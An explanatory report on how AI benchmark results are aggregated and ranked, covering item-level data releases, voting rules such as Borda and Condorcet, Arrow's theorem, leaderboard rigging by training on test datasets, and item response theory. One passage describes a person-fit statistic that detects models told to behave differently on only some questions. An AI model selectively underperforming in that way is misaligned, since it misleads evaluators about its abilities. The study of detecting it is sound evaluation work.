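Detailed reporting requires someone to label the items, and a benchmark split into enough small groups will show some weaknesses that are only due to chance. Burnell and colleagues suggest choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also note that researchers may be reluctant to report in detail because they fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish an analysis of the data first.

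Few researchers used to release such data. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that item-level results are still rarely shared and that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the totals. It is a position paper, so it offers no updated percentage.

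The paper does show that sharing is feasible by introducing OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Some of the data come from projects that had already released their results, such as HELM, a large collection of language model tests. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each record keeps the original question separate from the exact prompt the model received, and includes the model's settings, response and scores.

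The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks in earlier sections differ in how much detail they report. The Office Comprehension Benchmark reports both kinds of average, results by industry, file type and document feature, and the variation between runs. DeepResearchEval gives only average claim counts, which don't show how scores vary between reports. Ben Avraham and colleagues list coverage scores for 20 individual questions in one experiment, but their main factuality results are averages for each dataset. Readers can't calculate a median, a tail average or a threshold rate from those averages.

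Saved answers are worth publishing too, since Lage and Ostermann could rescore the FActScore biographies only because the originals were still available.

The main objection to publishing everything is contamination: test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its later scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats this problem as manageable. One compromise is to withhold the questions and publish only a task number, a subject and the count of each support label. Outsiders could not check the labels, but they could compute every summary in the comparison table. For DREAM's 231 tasks and three systems, the file would have 693 rows.

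## Ranking systems or estimating ability instead of averaging

Anyone who has every system's score on every task can also summarize the results without adding scores together. One approach ranks the systems on each task and combines the rankings. Another uses the scores to estimate a hidden ability, much as examiners do with a school test. Unlike averaging, neither method requires a gain of 0.10 to be worth the same on every task.

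### Win rate, Borda count and the Condorcet winner

A system's *win rate* on a task is the share of the other systems that it beats, and its *mean win rate* is the average over all tasks. The *Borda count* gives points for places instead. With $m$ systems, first place on a task earns $m-1$ points, second place $m-2$, and last place nothing. If there are no ties, the points on a task equal the number of systems beaten, so over $T$ tasks

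$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{\text{Borda points}}{T(m-1)}$$

and the two methods always produce the same order. The *Condorcet winner* is the system that beats every rival head to head, meaning on more tasks than it loses.

In this example, all three methods disagree with the mean about which system is best:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Borda points | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
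| K | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 5 | 5/6 |
| L | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4 | 4/6 |

K beats L on all three tasks and M on two of them, so K is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the most Borda points. M has the highest mean because its lead of 0.50 on task 3 outweighs its deficits of 0.10 on the other two.

The rank-based methods can also disagree with each other. If L had scored 0.50 on task 3, K would have come last there and tied with M on four Borda points, but K would still be the Condorcet winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that the Borda count favors broad acceptability over head-to-head dominance.

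Ranking the systems on each of DREAM's three datasets gives Smolagents five Borda points, Tongyi four and LangChain none. Smolagents is also the Condorcet winner, and the Borda ranking matches the ranking by published average.

### Eight voting rules on published leaderboards

Rofin and colleagues collected eight voting rules in their Vote'n'Rank framework, treating each task as a voter and each system as a candidate.

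| Rule | Which system it favors |
|---|---|
| Plurality | The one with the most first places |
| Borda | The one with the most points for all its places |
| Dowdall | The same, but with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
| Threshold | The one with the fewest last places |
| Baldwin | The last one left after repeatedly removing the system with the lowest Borda count |
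| Condorcet | The one that beats every other head to head, if it exists |
| Copeland | The one with the most head-to-head wins minus losses |
| Minimax | The one whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest |

They applied the rules to the leaderboards of GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a benchmark of video and language tasks. The largest change was in the rank of the human baseline, the scores of people who did the same tasks. On GLUE it rose from 15th under the mean to second under Plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best score on several tasks. Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland ranked it first on SuperGLUE. The impression that machines had overtaken people on these benchmarks therefore depended partly on averaging.

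Ranking systems with a voting rule still requires deciding how to weight the tasks. On SuperGLUE, no system was a Condorcet winner when all tasks had equal weight, but 10 of the 22 systems could become one under some choice of weights. Google's T5, for example, wins if two reading tasks get half the weight each and the others get none.

Rofin and colleagues also report that the full rankings under the mean and the Borda count correlated at only 0.41 on GLUE. That figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that both methods chose the same seven systems as the best and the same seven as the worst. Both results can be true only if the two methods reverse the order of about four-fifths of the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups. Their other low correlations, including those for the geometric mean in the previous section, may have the same problem.

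Voting rules can handle missing scores, because a head-to-head comparison can use only the tasks that both systems completed. The human baseline for VALUE covered only 6 of 11 tasks, so it had no overall mean, but it was still the Condorcet winner. When scores were deleted at random, Copeland's ranking changed the least on GLUE and SuperGLUE. Minimax was the least stable on VALUE, where the systems were so close that one missing score could change the order.

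Ranks are most useful for combining quantities with different units. In another test, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models on accuracy, computing requirements and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average accuracy, but DistilBERT, a much smaller model, came first in a Borda count that gave accuracy 40% of the weight and the other two 30% each. Averaging would have required deciding how many percentage points equal an hour of computing. Factuality scores don't need this kind of conversion unless a benchmark combines them with something else.

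### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. If a benchmark uses only the order of the systems on each task, it can't satisfy all four of these:

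1. *No dictator.* No single task decides the final ranking regardless of the others.
2. *Pareto efficiency.* If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of two systems depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, not on which other systems are on the leaderboard.
4. *Universality.* The method produces a ranking for any possible pattern of results, with at least three tasks and three systems.

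Mean win rate violates the third condition. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth system to an example with three systems and nine tasks.

| Tasks | Original order | Order with system 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, systems 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and system 3 has seven. With system 4 included, system 2 has 19 wins, system 1 has 16 and system 3 has nine. (The paper prints 17 for system 1, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) System 2 takes the lead even though the order of systems 1, 2 and 3 relative to one another hasn't changed on any task.

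System 4 ranks directly behind system 2 each time, as a slightly worse version of the same model would. Adding it gives system 2 nine extra wins but system 1 only six. A developer could therefore move up a win-rate leaderboard by submitting weaker variants of its own model.

Head-to-head comparisons avoid this problem because the result between two systems never depends on a third, but they don't always produce a ranking. On the same nine tasks, system 1 beats system 2 by six tasks to three, system 2 beats system 3 by seven to two, and system 3 beats system 1 by five to four. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which no system is best.

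The theorem does not apply to the mean, because the mean uses the size of the scores. Adding a system never changes the other systems' averages.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often the third condition fails in practice. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how many additions changed the existing order. Under the Borda count, about eight of the 28 additions did so on GLUE and about five of 20 on SuperGLUE. Under Copeland, about three did on GLUE and about one on SuperGLUE. No additions changed the order under the mean.

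### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily irrelevant changes can alter a ranking, which they call *sensitivity*, in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They compared it with *diversity*, the extent to which the order of the systems differs between tasks. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders look random.

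For win-rate benchmarks, they took the top fifth of systems and searched the rest for the subset that, when added, would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading system could move half the length of the list or more.

Averages need a different test, because adding a system can't change the other systems' averages. For this test, the researchers made a different irrelevant change: they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between systems on that task but should leave their order intact. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changed the final ranking the most.

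More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of system pairs that changed order for benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.50 when sensitivity was measured as the largest change in any one system's rank. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and noise could reverse the order of 54% of its pairs. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and noise could reverse 12%.

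These are worst cases, because the search could replace 99% or more of a task's answers, which practically removes the task from the average. For a benchmark that averages scores, high sensitivity therefore means that the ranking depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. This is almost bound to happen when tasks rank the systems differently. If one system is better at law and another at chemistry, their order has to depend on how much each subject counts. The ranking would be perfectly stable if all the tasks were identical, but the benchmark would then test only one thing.

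### When rankings fit together

Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must work for every possible pattern of results, but real results may be more orderly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for patterns that allow a consistent ranking. The voters in their study are metrics rather than tasks. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they rank language models by accuracy, running time and output length.

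The best-known of these patterns is the *single-peaked* one. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the systems can stand in a line such that each metric has one favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For the subject Human Aging, one such line is GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5:

| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
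| Running time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Output length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but none ranks the middle model, GPT-4-0613, last. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the others by two metrics to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 by the same margin, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that head-to-head majorities always give a consistent ranking when the voters' rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. This method also meets Arrow's other conditions.

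Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them (40.9%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. But four of the six available metrics were near-identical versions of accuracy, so their rankings can hardly differ. Of the combinations that used only those four, 99% were single-peaked on every subject, compared with 33.1% of those that included running time or output length. Small groups of models also made single-peaked rankings more likely, and 60 of the 83 groups had only three to five members.

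Single-peakedness is sufficient for a consistent ranking but not necessary. Across all combinations and subjects, head-to-head majorities had no cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But in 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one group of models and metrics produced a cycle.

Nobody seems to have run this test on factuality scores, with research questions as the voters. There is no obvious reason why questions about tax law, medicine and history should all fit one line of systems, although a few systems that differ mainly in overall quality might pass the test.

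A benchmark can also leave two systems unranked. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compare neural network training algorithms by speed and final performance. One algorithm ranks above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. Otherwise the two are "incomparable". Applied to DREAM's three datasets, this rule would rank Smolagents and Tongyi above LangChain, which scores lower than both on every dataset, but would not rank Smolagents and Tongyi against each other.

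### How many datasets it takes to rig a leaderboard

A developer can raise a score dishonestly by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would need to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on that dataset and changes nothing else.

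When models are ranked by mean score, a model that trails the leader by an average of $\Delta$ over $T$ datasets needs a total gain of $T\Delta$ to catch up. The easiest way to get it is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. For example, a model that trails by 0.10 over 57 datasets needs a total gain of 5.7, so gaining 0.40 on each of 15 datasets would be enough.

The researchers repeated the calculation for all 22 models on the MMLU benchmark and all 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the median number of datasets needed.

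| Method | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Head-to-head majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because it ignores the size of a win. If rival systems score 0.60 on a task, a perfect score raises a system's mean much more than a 0.61 would, but both count equally toward its win rate.

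These medians include many weak models that no one would expect to reach first place. Cheating is a greater concern among models already near the top, where the advantage of win rate is less clear. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place under the mean by training on at most five datasets, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With only 22 models, though, the margins of error overlap widely. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 0.98% for the mean, 0.49% for mean win rate and 0.33% for head-to-head majority.

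Win rate therefore resists manipulation by training on the test, but it can be manipulated by adding systems. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), began with mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, because win rates depend on which models take part and are very sensitive to small differences in scores. CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

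### Separating ability from difficulty

*Item response theory* comes from the design of examinations. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$. In the notation of *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), the probability that the system gets the task right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

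The probability is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results.

The main advantage is that systems don't have to answer the same tasks to be compared. Suppose one system has answered only tasks of difficulty 0 and got 73% right, while another has answered only tasks of difficulty 2 and got 50% right. The first has the higher average. The Rasch model gives the first an ability of 1 and the second an ability of 2, and predicts that the second would get 88% of the easier tasks right.

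This works only if other systems have answered both kinds of task, because otherwise there is no way to tell that the second kind is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's average failure rate isn't a reliable guide to its difficulty, because it depends on how capable the tested models were. If a system declines the tasks it would get wrong, its estimated ability will be too high, just as its average over answered tasks would be.

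When every system answers every task, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as the average does. Its best estimate of a system's ability is the value of $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_t \sigma(\theta - b_t) = \text{number of tasks the system got right}$$

The left side rises with $\theta$, so a model with more right answers always gets a higher ability estimate, whichever tasks it got right. Stanford CRFM confirmed this in a 2025 post, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*. On a dataset of online comments, ability estimates and average scores had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models in the same order.

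CRFM uses the Rasch model mainly to save money. It estimated question difficulties from the answers of 183 models to more than 78,000 questions. It can now test a new model adaptively, choosing each question so that its difficulty matches the current estimate of the model's ability.

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks distinguish equally well between strong and weak systems. A two-parameter version drops this assumption by giving each task a *discrimination* $a$:

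$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this version to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold among the items in each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight.

The two-parameter model can rank systems differently from the average because its ability estimate depends on a weighted score, the sum of $a_t$ over the tasks that a system got right. Each weight $a_t$ reflects how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones, which may have little to do with what users need. A question about drug doses that strong and weak systems get wrong equally often would have almost no weight.

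### Fitting these models to factuality scores

Current factuality benchmarks are a poor fit for these models, partly because they test too few systems. Human examinations often have thousands of candidates, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the estimates unstable even with nearly 200 systems. They split the systems into two halves, used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions of one benchmark, and checked those questions on the second. There, the questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* considers 12 systems of varied ability enough for stable difficulty estimates, but DREAM tested only three.

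Second, most item response models expect right-or-wrong answers, but a factuality score is a ratio. This obstacle is smaller. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to fractions between 0 and 1. The fractions in that paper are the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct options in multiple-choice questions.

The third problem is harder to solve. Systems can answer different selections of tasks, but each task must be the same for every system that attempts it, or it has no single difficulty. In DREAM or FActScore, the judge checks claims that each system writes, so the same prompt produces different claims for different systems. A system that makes only safe, obvious claims would appear to have high ability. A benchmark with a fixed checklist, such as GAMUT, doesn't have this problem.

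### One ability or several

Using a single ability score assumes that systems differ along one dimension. The Rasch model predicts that a system with higher ability is more likely to succeed on every task than one with lower ability. A system that is excellent at chemistry and poor at law gets an ability score in the middle, which hides its weakness in law just as an average does.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. One of the three was truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses harmful requests (correlation 0.01). A combined "safety ability" would therefore be a poor measure of truthfulness.

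Academic knowledge is closer to one-dimensional. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated one ability for science and technology subjects and another for all other subjects, and the two correlated at 0.965. Two abilities still fitted the data better than one. The high correlation mostly shows that models good at one group of subjects tend to be good at the other, but a few models could still have a marked weakness in one group.

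One solution is to estimate several abilities for each system. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a multidimensional model in which each question has its own weights for combining these abilities. This requires more data. When *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tried to fit such a model to 71 language models and 1,100 medical questions, the estimates were unstable. It instead used a separate two-parameter model for each of 11 medical topics, which amounts to reporting scores by subject.

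Item response models can also flag an uneven system, though they don't show where it is weak. A *person-fit* statistic measures how well a system's pattern of answers matches its estimated ability. It is low for a system that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones, even if its total is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be extra cautious on only some of the questions. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases, but also 10% of normal models. It might also detect an unexplained failure on easy factual tasks.

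### What ranks leave out

Ranking discards the size of differences. On DREAM's datasets, Tongyi's lead of 0.94 points over Smolagents on DeepResearch Bench counts as much as Smolagents' lead of 5.21 points on LiveResearchBench, although the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. In the example with systems K, L and M, suppose each report has 30 claims, all either supported or contradicted. K wins under every rank-based method, but its three reports contain 27 false claims and M's contain 18, so someone who has to correct the reports would prefer M.

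Ranks also don't measure the absolute rate of false claims. If every system halved its errors on every task, no win rate would change. A system that is right 95% of the time could have the same win rate among strong rivals as a system that is right 30% of the time has among weak ones. Ability estimates are on a relative scale too, although one can convert them back into expected scores for a particular set of tasks.

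LangChain has the lowest score on all three of DREAM's datasets, so its Borda count is 0. Its average score shows that a little under half of its checked claims are supported, counting partial support as half. Its Borda count would still be 0 if all of its checked claims were false.
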